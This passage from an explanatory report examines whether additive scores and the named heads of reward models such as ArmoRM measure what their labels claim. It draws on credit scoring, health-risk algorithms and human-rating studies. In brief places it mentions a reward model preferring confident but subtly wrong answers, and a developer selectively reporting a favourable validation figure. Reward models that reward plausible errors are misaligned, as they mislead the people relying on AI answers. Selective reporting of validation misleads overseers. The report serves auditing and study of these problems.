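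The contest also showed how easily people confuse a readable explanation with a correct one. The organizers gave judges partial explanations for four applicants and asked them to predict the models' outputs. The judges could not use the entrants' interactive displays or check whether an explanation was faithful to its model, so a misleading explanation could score well if it was easy to apply. FICO ran a separate evaluation using criteria it did not publish and ranked the transparent model first.

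### What bank supervisors ask for

American supervisors changed their guidance on models in 2026. On April 17, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped model validation at large banks since 2011. The new text, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It names three components of validation:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, and how good the evidence for them is.
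- Outcomes analysis: how the model's outputs compare with what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The asthma case shows why a bank would want more than outcomes analysis. Comparing predictions with deaths would have supported the asthma term, because patients with asthma did die less often. People who knew how hospitals treated these patients objected to the term, and reviewing a model's assumptions with such people is part of evaluating its conceptual soundness. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models as more practical alternatives.

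The Federal Reserve's guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Banks that buy a model may never see its code or data, but the Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for them to understand the model's design and compare its outputs with outcomes.

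The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act by themselves) because both are new and changing quickly. The day the guidance came out, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also announced plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

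On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, including systems that make credit decisions. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. It creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners may draw on the usual principles of model validation, but adapt them to systems that change often or give different outputs for the same input. Both documents apply to banks, so they place no duty on a company that trains a chatbot with a reward model.

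### Reasons for refusing a loan

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application, according to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The reasons must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a page from the trade association America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply cite its internal policy or tell applicants that their score was too low.

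The two-layer model can produce such reasons from its own arithmetic by selecting the two subscales that added most to an applicant's risk, then the two conditions that added most within each. For one demonstration applicant with a 95.2 percent risk of default, delinquency contributed 1.973 points and Trade Open Time 1.947. The four reasons were a recent delinquency on the public record, too few accounts without late payments, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The last two are one reason, because anyone under 48 months is also under 69, so even exactly calculated reasons need some editing before they go into a letter.

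The law requires lenders to disclose much less than this calculation provides. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. An applicant could use such a notice to spot a wrong entry in a credit file, but not to recompute the score or find out how much the factor mattered.

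This duty was still in force in December 2026, although the rules around it had changed. In 2022 the CFPB had issued a circular stating that using a complex algorithm for credit decisions does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The agency withdrew this interpretation on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation stayed in place. The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. The main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) include none to refusal notices. They end liability for policies that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programs.

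Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to tell customers when AI plays a part in decisions about them, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. Such a right is useful when the data are facts a customer can recognize, such as a missed payment in March.

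### The credit model beside ArmoRM

The second layer of the credit model and the last step of ArmoRM are both weighted sums of named scores. Most of the differences between the two models are in the steps before the sum.

| | Two-layer credit model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 23 features from credit bureaus | The text of a prompt and an answer, which a feature extractor turns into unlabeled numbers |
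| Components | 10 subscales, none of which share a feature | 19 heads, all of which use the same internal state |
| Weights | Fixed for all applicants | New for each prompt, from a gating network |
| Constraints | No negative weights, and a set direction for the effect of certain features | No negative weights before the length correction, and no set direction for the effect of anything in the text |
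| Observable outcome | Whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years | None comparable, only ratings and preferences from people or language models |

The main difference between a credit score and a reward model with named components is that the credit score's inputs exist outside the model. A credit bureau records the average age of an applicant's accounts before anyone calculates a score, and the applicant, the bank and a court can all check it against the same statements. A subscale name such as "delinquency" only indicates which records the subscale uses, and the model's structure guarantees that it uses no others. Calling a reward head "honesty" implies that it detects honesty in an answer, which the model's structure can't guarantee.

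Suppose Chen and colleagues had kept the ten names and the fixed weights but computed every subscale from a neural network's summary of the whole credit file. The second layer's formula and the display would be the same, but the delinquency score could now respond to the age of the accounts, and people reading the model would have no way of knowing. Multi-Head ProbeRM, the reward model with five equally weighted heads, is close to this hypothetical version because it has fixed weights like the credit model but lacks that model's recorded inputs.

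## How have transparent additive scores misled the people checking them?

People can draw wrong conclusions from a score they can read, even when its inputs are recorded and its weights are fixed, as in the two-layer credit model. An auditor reading the combining layer of a reward model can make the same mistakes.

### Equally accurate models with different graphs

People often want to use an additive model's graphs to learn about the world and not only about the model, for example to find out whether race is linked to reoffending in a set of court records. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) examined how safe this is in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* They fitted generalized additive models to the same data with several algorithms and compared the graphs.

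One of their datasets is named after COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and has six features, including race, sex and length of stay. Six of the algorithms reached an AUC between 0.742 and 0.745, so accuracy was no reason to prefer one over another, but their graphs differed. Two algorithms produced models in which race had a clear effect, and a third produced a model in which it had almost none. The first two models differed on length of stay, which had no effect on predicted risk in one and raised it steeply in the other.

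The disagreement about race comes partly from how an algorithm handles overlapping features. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each shape function from many small decision trees. The standard version adds trees to each feature in turn, so every feature can account for part of the outcome. Chang and colleagues also made a sparse version, which adds each new tree to whichever feature would reduce the error most. If two features carry similar information, this version attributes most of the effect to the stronger one, and the graph of the weaker one stays flat.

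Suppose that 95 percent of defendants either belong to a racial minority and live in a certain neighbourhood, or do neither. Model A adds 0.5 to the log-odds for belonging to the minority and 0.5 for living in the neighbourhood. Model B adds 1.0 for the neighbourhood and nothing for race. Both models give those 95 percent identical scores, so their accuracy is nearly the same. An auditor who reads Model B will correctly report that it adds nothing for race, but most members of the minority still get the extra 1.0. The models differ only for the remaining 5 percent. For example, a member of the minority who lives elsewhere gets 0.5 from Model A and nothing from Model B.

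If the rare cases are where such models differ, the errors of a sparse model may fall mostly on small groups. Chang and colleagues checked this with the same kind of loss that developers use to train reward models. These are the results for COMPAS:

| Group | Defendants | Loss, standard EBM | Loss, sparse EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% |
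| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.5% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can discriminate against small groups. The COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this, since the largest increase rests on 31 people and the smallest group did better under the sparse model. Their second test used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The sparse model increased the loss by 5.2 percent for white people and by 19 percent for the 271 people recorded as "Other", but it was also 5.3 percent worse overall, so the two models were not equally good. A third comparison, also on the census data, is more convincing. Removing race from the standard EBM raised the overall loss by only 0.15 percent but raised the loss for 311 Native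 American people by 5.6 percent, which an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models, including the standard EBM, because these models tend to use more of the features and can follow sudden jumps in the data. In intensive-care records, the EBM graph showed the risk of death dipping near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which would make the dips the same kind of effect as the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Models with smooth curves missed the dips. However, when the team generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump at 225, so a jump in one of these graphs can come from the fitting method. Rich Caruana, first author of the 2015 pneumonia study, also co-wrote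 this paper, and the EBM grew out of that line of work.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that when many models fit the data about equally well, it is more likely that some of them are simple enough to understand. That is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two readable models that disagree about race. Rudin and colleagues also regard sparsity as usually part of interpretability for data in named columns, while Chang and colleagues want models to spread their effects over more features so that people can notice a bias.

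An auditor of one deployed model can leave part of this dispute aside, because the model's graphs show how it uses each input, though not how any other model does. Rudin and colleagues describe how the news organization ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important and then, in their view, wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. A flat graph for race also doesn't show that people of different races get similar scores. An auditor has to test that by comparing the scores. Correlated components raise a similar problem for the weights of a reward model.

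### An input that is itself a score

Most inputs to Chen and colleagues' two-layer credit model are facts that people recognize, but the external risk estimate is a score that somebody else calculated. A reader can see how many points an estimate of 60 earns, but not why the applicant has a 60 instead of an 85.

This estimate is the only input to its subscale. If the applicant in the published example had an estimate of 81 or higher, the default risk in that subscale would fall from 81.9 percent to about 20 percent.

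The external estimate also appears in the explanations. Chen and colleagues' software produces short rules that summarize the model's predictions. One rule covers 700 people whose estimate was 63 or lower and who owed at least 73 percent of their revolving credit limit. The model rated all of them as high risk. Three of the four such rules printed in the paper include the external estimate. A customer who receives one of these three is told, in part, that one score was low because another was low. This is uncomfortably close to giving a low credit score as the reason for a refusal, which lenders are not allowed to do.

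An opaque input can also weaken the separation between subscales. Only the delinquency subscale uses the delinquency features, but the external estimate may also depend on late payments. Suppose one late payment lowers an applicant's estimate from 72 to 70. That crosses the threshold at 71 and adds 0.748 points, which raises the risk in the estimate's own subscale from about 50 to 67 percent. The late payment would then count twice, and someone reading the delinquency subscale would see only part of its effect.

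The estimate is still a number that somebody recorded before the model ran. An auditor can check that the lender entered it correctly, group past borrowers by their estimates and count the defaults in each group. These checks can establish that the estimate predicts default, but not what went into it or whether it relies on something that the lender would not be allowed to use directly. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models that people can understand fully from models that they can understand only in part, and generally prefer fully understandable models for data of this kind. People who don't have the estimate's formula can understand the credit model only in part. The model's owner could ask the supplier for the formula, or retrain the model without the estimate and measure how much accuracy it loses.

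A hospital could introduce the same problem without changing any of the graphs. Suppose it stopped relying on doctors to record asthma and had a language model search the clinical notes for signs of it instead. The input would keep its name, but it might now include everyone who had ever used an inhaler, and the graph would not show the change. Every input to a reward model's combining layer is also produced by a model, so its name may not match what it measures.

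### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Even a model with clear inputs can predict the wrong thing. Many American health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They use commercial risk scores to help choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, investigated one of the most widely used scores. They do not say in the main text whether it was additive, but the fault lay in what its makers had trained it to predict, and an accurate additive model with the same target would have shared it.

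The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict a patient's medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study used this prediction as a measure of need. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This is because Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number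 of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work or child care, and to lower trust and possible bias in dealings with doctors. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

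A doctor shown a full set of graphs for the score would probably have approved of it. Diabetes and heart failure would have added points, as expected in a measure of need, even though the number of points would have been right for spending. Unexpected predictors sometimes give readers a better clue that a model reflects health care use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, although they have little to do with strokes and mainly identify people who use a lot of health care.

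To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. Ordinary measures of performance varied much less. The total-cost model's highest-scoring patients accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, and the chronic-conditions model's accounted for 12.1 percent.

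Human review did not correct the problem either. Doctors made many of the enrollment decisions, and 19.2 percent of the patients who joined the program were Black. Within each score level, choosing patients at random would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors had the patients' records, so they had the information to do better than the score, but they largely reproduced its pattern.

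After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Switching to a target that combined health with cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same, cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Researchers disagree about whether a standard validity check would have caught the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much health care people use. Cost would pass as a measure of use, but if evaluators are testing the name "health need", comparing the diagnoses and laboratory results of Black and white patients with equal scores is a test of construct validity, and that comparison exposed the fault. Such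 a test may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients, though someone still has to propose the alternative targets and decide which groups to compare.

Rudin and colleagues would answer that reading a model should be one step in a longer process of correcting the data, the evaluation and even the training objective. That is sensible advice, but in this case health records revealed the fault, not a reading of the model. Unusually for outsiders, Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective as well as the patients' later health. An auditor of a reward model should likewise ask what each head learned to predict. ArmoRM's honesty head, for instance, learned to predict grades from GPT-4.

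### Errors that readers missed

One reason to show people a formula is to help them notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with help from a linear regression, the simplest kind of additive model. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used two or eight features, depending on the group. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers matched the models so that nearly all the predictions were identical.

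The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This works reasonably well for ordinary apartments but badly for one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the researchers invented as a test. Without a term for the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, an additive model adds $350,000 for the third bathroom however few bedrooms there are, so the prediction was far too high. The researchers tested how far people would move away from it.

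| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

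The participants had understood the formula. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature version were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people who had a model.

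Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload: people who were busy with the coefficients overlooked the strange layout. Anchoring is another possible explanation. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, so those who guessed well had just written down a high number. The gap remained in the fourth experiment, which omitted this step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning made the gap disappear, which fits the overload theory. But it also told people exactly where to look, and an auditor searching for an unknown fault wouldn't have that help.

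The second experiment closely replicated the first, although the same team ran both. The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50, and the paper acknowledges that experts, or people working with other models, might behave differently. The study also provides a good argument for transparency, because the researchers could see the $350,000 coefficient and so knew which apartment the model would get wrong. With a black box, they would have had to search for such a case. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had also looked at the model's rules in general, whereas the participants judged one apartment at a time.

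A developer who studies a reward model's combining layer and then writes answers to exploit it is working as the researchers did. Someone who glances at 19 component scores beside each answer is in much the same position as the participants, who had the most trouble with the visible eight-feature formula in the first two experiments. Rudin and colleagues claim only that readable models let people decide whether to trust them, not that people will trust the right predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could improve those decisions by flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the formula until they request it.

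### The claims that these failures concern

The COMPAS models mainly concern the weighting claim. A model can give race no points and still produce scores that differ by race, because other features correlate with race. If the model's owner says race plays no part at all, the completeness claim is also in question.

The external risk estimate is a problem for completeness, because unknown facts about an applicant can affect the score through it. Its name is also too vague to test. A prediction of cost was wrongly named a measure of need, and the outcome claim also failed, because sicker patients missed out on the program.

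In the apartment experiments, the model used exactly the formula and weights it displayed. The naming claim failed for the unusual apartments, where the number labeled as a price was not a good estimate of the actual price. The wider problem was with the readers, and it could affect any claim that people test by looking at individual cases. No one found an arithmetic error in any of these models, although arithmetic is what a readable sum makes easiest to check.

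## Do the components of a reward model measure what their names say?

Nobody records how honest a chatbot's answers are in the way doctors record which patients have asthma. To test whether a reward component named "honesty" measures honesty, an auditor has to find other evidence of how honest the answers are and compare the component's scores with it.

### How to test a name

Psychologists have this problem with questionnaires. They can't observe a trait such as boldness directly, so they compare questionnaire scores with other measurements. Boldness scores should correlate strongly with other measures of boldness (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of unrelated traits (discriminant validity). A multitrait–multimethod matrix shows both by listing the correlations between several traits, each measured in more than one way.

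*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes such a check on a questionnaire for language models. The researchers correlated models' scores on the questionnaire with their scores on an established personality test. They expected boldness to correlate with openness, and unrelated traits to correlate little. They also compared the questionnaire scores with ratings of 2,500 of the models' responses. They relied mainly on people's ratings of a sample of 300, because a language model judge might share the tested models' biases. The same worry applies to ArmoRM's honesty head because GPT-4 supplied its training grades. Agreement with another GPT model would therefore be weak evidence that the head measures honesty.

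Suppose an auditor collects 500 answers to factual questions and asks fact-checkers to rate the answers' honesty and users to rate their helpfulness. The correlations below are invented.

| | Honesty, according to fact-checkers | Helpfulness, according to users |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty head | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The honesty head is close to being a second helpfulness head. Its scores agree more closely with the users' ratings of helpfulness than with the fact-checkers' ratings, which the helpfulness head predicts almost as well as the honesty head does. A developer could still present the honesty head as validated by publishing only its moderate agreement with the fact-checkers (0.55).

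Some overlap between honesty and helpfulness scores is legitimate, because a false answer is rarely helpful. Editing the answers makes it easier to separate the two qualities. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a judge valid if its verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and changes after a minimal edit that does. Turning an answer into bullet points should not change its honesty score, but replacing a real source with an invented one should lower it. Adding a polite opening to bomb-making instructions should not raise their safety score.

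Agreement with existing labels can't replace such tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues also built predictors that used only the surface form of the answers and reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. A head that responded mainly to length and formatting could therefore appear to agree with human judgment.

An auditor also has to know whether a safety head's scores should rise or fall with a helpfulness head's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected separate preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two answers to ordinary requests. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected answer in training. Reward models trained on only one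 kind of pair did much worse than chance on the other. A safety head and a helpfulness head should therefore often disagree on dangerous requests. If both score a refusal above a bomb recipe, the helpfulness head may be measuring general approval.

### Names from dataset columns

ArmoRM's honesty head would have learned the same weights under any other name, because a head's name plays no part in its training. The name comes from a column heading in a dataset, so its meaning depends on who filled in the column and what instructions they had.

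The full names on the model card by Wang and colleagues make this clearer than the short ones. The honesty head is "ultrafeedback-honesty", the safety head is "beavertails-is_safe", and the readability head is "code-readability". A reader who saw only "readability" could easily think that head judges prose. "Argilla-judge_lm" refers to a judge and "prometheus-score" to a dataset, so neither name identifies a quality that an auditor could test. A head can also learn from more than one source, as the instruction-following head did from UltraFeedback and 2,400 examples in a separate maths dataset.

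The grading instructions may define one quality in terms of another. Argilla, which makes tools for building datasets, publishes a rubric in the style of UltraFeedback that defines helpfulness by how correct and informative an answer is. A grader who follows it has to give a wrong answer a lower helpfulness score, so a helpfulness head trained on such scores should respond to correctness.

Other datasets leave the definition largely to the raters. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They asked for the more helpful and honest answer and told workers that lying isn't helpful, so their helpfulness labels also reflect honesty, to the extent that workers noticed dishonesty. Workers often didn't notice it, and they frequently preferred answers with web links that led nowhere. Crowdworkers and the company's researchers agreed on only about 63 percent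 of pairs.

A test with answers written by people showed a similar weakness in the resulting reward model. On a question about American presidential elections, the model strongly preferred a detailed explanation with subtle errors to an answer that admitted ignorance. It chose correctly on 86 percent of the test, but its three most confident mistakes were all of this type. Bai and colleagues point out that the training answers all came from language models, so they may not have included anything like a misleading answer written by a person.

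GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels by grading four answers to a prompt together on each quality. *UltraFeedback* (2023) recommends this because it gives the grader points of reference and makes its standards more consistent. But an answer might then get a higher grade for honesty because the other three were worse. ArmoRM's honesty head scores one answer at a time, so it cannot reproduce the other answers' effect on the grade.

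Columns can also contain errors. Staff at Argilla found that some of UltraFeedback's highest-rated answers had an overall score of 10 but a very negative written critique. They identified about 2,000 suspect cases, a small share of the roughly 256,000 answers. But ArmoRM has a head trained on the overall-score column, and the paper's list of data problems doesn't mention this one.

### Repeated names and uneven labels

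Laguna and colleagues, who built the concept bottleneck reward model, objected that ArmoRM repeats concepts, labels them unevenly and does not test them individually. The repetition is the least serious of these problems for an audit. Helpfulness, complexity and instruction following each appear twice among the 19 heads, but merging each pair would have hidden the differences between their judges and rubrics.

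An auditor can check whether the two helpfulness heads, which are supposed to measure the same quality, correlate more closely with each other than either does with the honesty head. If they don't, "helpfulness" has no stable meaning in this model. The ArmoRM paper doesn't report these correlations.

The uneven labels are a bigger problem. Each head was trained on particular kinds of prompts but scores every prompt. The HelpSteer prompts, for instance, were all business tasks such as summarizing a document, and the readability head was trained only on ratings of code. A readability score for a poem is therefore an extrapolation, and no rater defined what it should mean. The same is true of the code-complexity score in the example about synonyms.

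Laguna and colleagues avoided this in their own model by having GPT-4o label every pair for every concept. But their description suggests that GPT-4o rated all ten concepts in a single request, which could make the ratings more alike than they should be. This wouldn't show up in their accuracy figures, which are based on the same labels.

### Correlated ratings and halo effects

People's ratings of different qualities are often strongly correlated before any head is trained on them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for HelpSteer, the dataset used to train five of ArmoRM's heads, and for the paper's own newer dataset, which has the same five attributes. The agreement figures are weighted Cohen's kappas, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

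| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 (first collection, final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.47, 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47, 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29, 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34, 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness ratings means that each accounts for about 89 percent of the variation in the other. Such data gives a helpfulness head little training signal that a correctness head would not also get. The correlation is also higher than the agreement between two people about helpfulness alone (0.79). The comparison is rough because these are different statistics, but in a good multitrait–multimethod matrix, two measurements of the same quality agree better than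 measurements of different qualities.

Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the 0.94 correlation to newer language models nearly always writing coherently, so that factual accuracy decides whether an answer helps. *HelpSteer* (2023) similarly treats the correlations in the older data as a sign of what influences perceived helpfulness. Both explanations are plausible, but the same people rated all five attributes, so liking an answer overall could also have led them to rate it higher on every attribute.

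The agreement figures suggest how well any head could do. Clearer instructions helped raise them, but so did the HelpSteer2 team's decisions to keep only the three most similar ratings of each answer and to remove about 10 percent of the samples because annotators differed too much on helpfulness. ArmoRM's heads learned from the older HelpSteer, where only one person rated each answer. If ideas of coherence varied as much among those annotators as in the first round of HelpSteer2, the coherence head had very noisy labels.

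A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920 and describes a test for it in language models. The model rates one quality of something, then rates it again after reading praise or criticism of an unrelated quality. There is a halo effect if the rating rises after praise or falls after criticism.

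Language models that grade text also show halo effects, though perhaps no more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 12 models grading essays. Raw correlations between a judge's scores for different traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but these alone don't establish a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things. A corrected measure still averaged 0.26. On two sets of essays that people had graded on the same scales, the typical judge scored 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Replacing human raters with a language model would not obviously have made HelpSteer's labels more prone to halo effects, although the study tested essays rather than chatbot answers.

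A second study looked at ratings of chatbot answers directly. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on each of five qualities. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden factors that could account for the correlations between ratings. One factor was closely tied to completeness (0.84), correctness (0.81) and style (0.81), but hardly at all to safety (0.10). GPT-4o's ratings for style and correctness therefore had much in common, as they would if a well-written answer seemed more correct. A second factor was tied more closely to correctness (0.57) than to style (0.33), so the two ratings were not interchangeable. Safety looked separate, but possibly only because few of the prompts invited a dangerous answer.

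A common precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this for its main results and cites research on halo effects in people and language models. Judging criteria separately can make the ratings more independent, but the heads still share a feature extractor.

Training can tie the heads together as well. Zhang and colleagues, who trained named heads alongside an ordinary preference head, proved under certain assumptions that

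$$\text{mean of the components} \;\ge\; c \times \text{preference score} - \varepsilon$$

Here c and ε are constants. They see this as a benefit because a strong preference score guarantees a reasonable average on the named qualities. It both helps and hurts the claim that the components measure what their names say. If the annotators liked confident errors, such an error would get a high preference score, and the guarantee would also raise the lower bound on its average component score. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of ε.

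### Single heads against people's choices

*PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of personalized answers, tested each head of QRM, a reward model with heads for the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The test counted how often each head gave the higher score to the answer that people had chosen. The verbosity head was notably accurate on the easy pairs, which often set a personalized answer against a general one. This is little evidence that the head measures personalization, since the personalized answers may just have been longer. Overall, the five scores had little correlation with people's choices, so a quality that mattered to these people had no component of its own.

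A head's accuracy in predicting people's choices is therefore a poor test of whether it measures what its name says. A head that measures verbosity perfectly should predict the wrong answer when people prefer the shorter one, and a poor honesty head can still predict choices correctly if honest answers also happen to be well written. The choice may also depend on a value judgment. *Helpful or Safe?* examines a popular version of UltraFeedback that reduces separate ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer, and points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, choosing one answer means favoring one quality over the other.

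### An audit of ArmoRM's 19 heads

The only direct audit of all 19 ArmoRM heads so far appears to be an unreviewed post that an online forum rejected under its rule against text written with the help of language models. The post counts a head as valid if it prefers the chosen answer in at least 65 percent of pairs and meets two further statistical conditions. On 800 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, the post reports 1 valid head, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2. It concludes that the heads work when the test data isolate the right quality.

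The post's own numbers don't fully support these counts. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five heads ranked correctly. The last column covers pairs whose answers differ by at least two points on the named attribute and by at most one on each of the other four.

| Head | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, mainly one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
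| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |

Four of the five heads in the table are below 65 percent in the second column, although the post claims that 18 of 19 heads passed on that measure. The post also reports results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but ArmoRM has no heads with these names, so the post may have attached some labels to the wrong outputs. The names of the five heads in the table are correct, and the results for verbosity and complexity are plausible, but the figures for "safety" could belong to another head.

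The mix of pairs in the sample is a simpler explanation than broken heads for the low scores on Anthropic's pairs. The post combined pairs chosen for helpfulness with pairs chosen for harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues had found that reward models trained only for helpfulness do much worse than guessing on harmlessness pairs. Suppose a helpfulness head ranks 70 percent of helpfulness pairs correctly and 30 percent of harmlessness pairs. If two thirds of the sample were harmlessness pairs, the head would score 43 percent overall, almost exactly the reported figure, while working as intended. Harmlessness pairs make up only about a quarter of the data that Bai and colleagues describe, but the post used the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample and doesn't report how many were of each kind.

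By the same reasoning, a working safety head should have scored about 57 percent on that sample, but the post reports 52 percent. Noisy labels or a mix-up between heads could explain part of the difference.

The high scores on RewardBench are no better evidence that the names are accurate. If 17 heads with different names all pass the same test, the test probably measures something they share, such as general quality. The supposed safety head ranked 81 percent of maths pairs correctly, although safety has little to do with maths. That result is evidence against discriminant validity, but by the post's criterion, such accuracy counts as a success.

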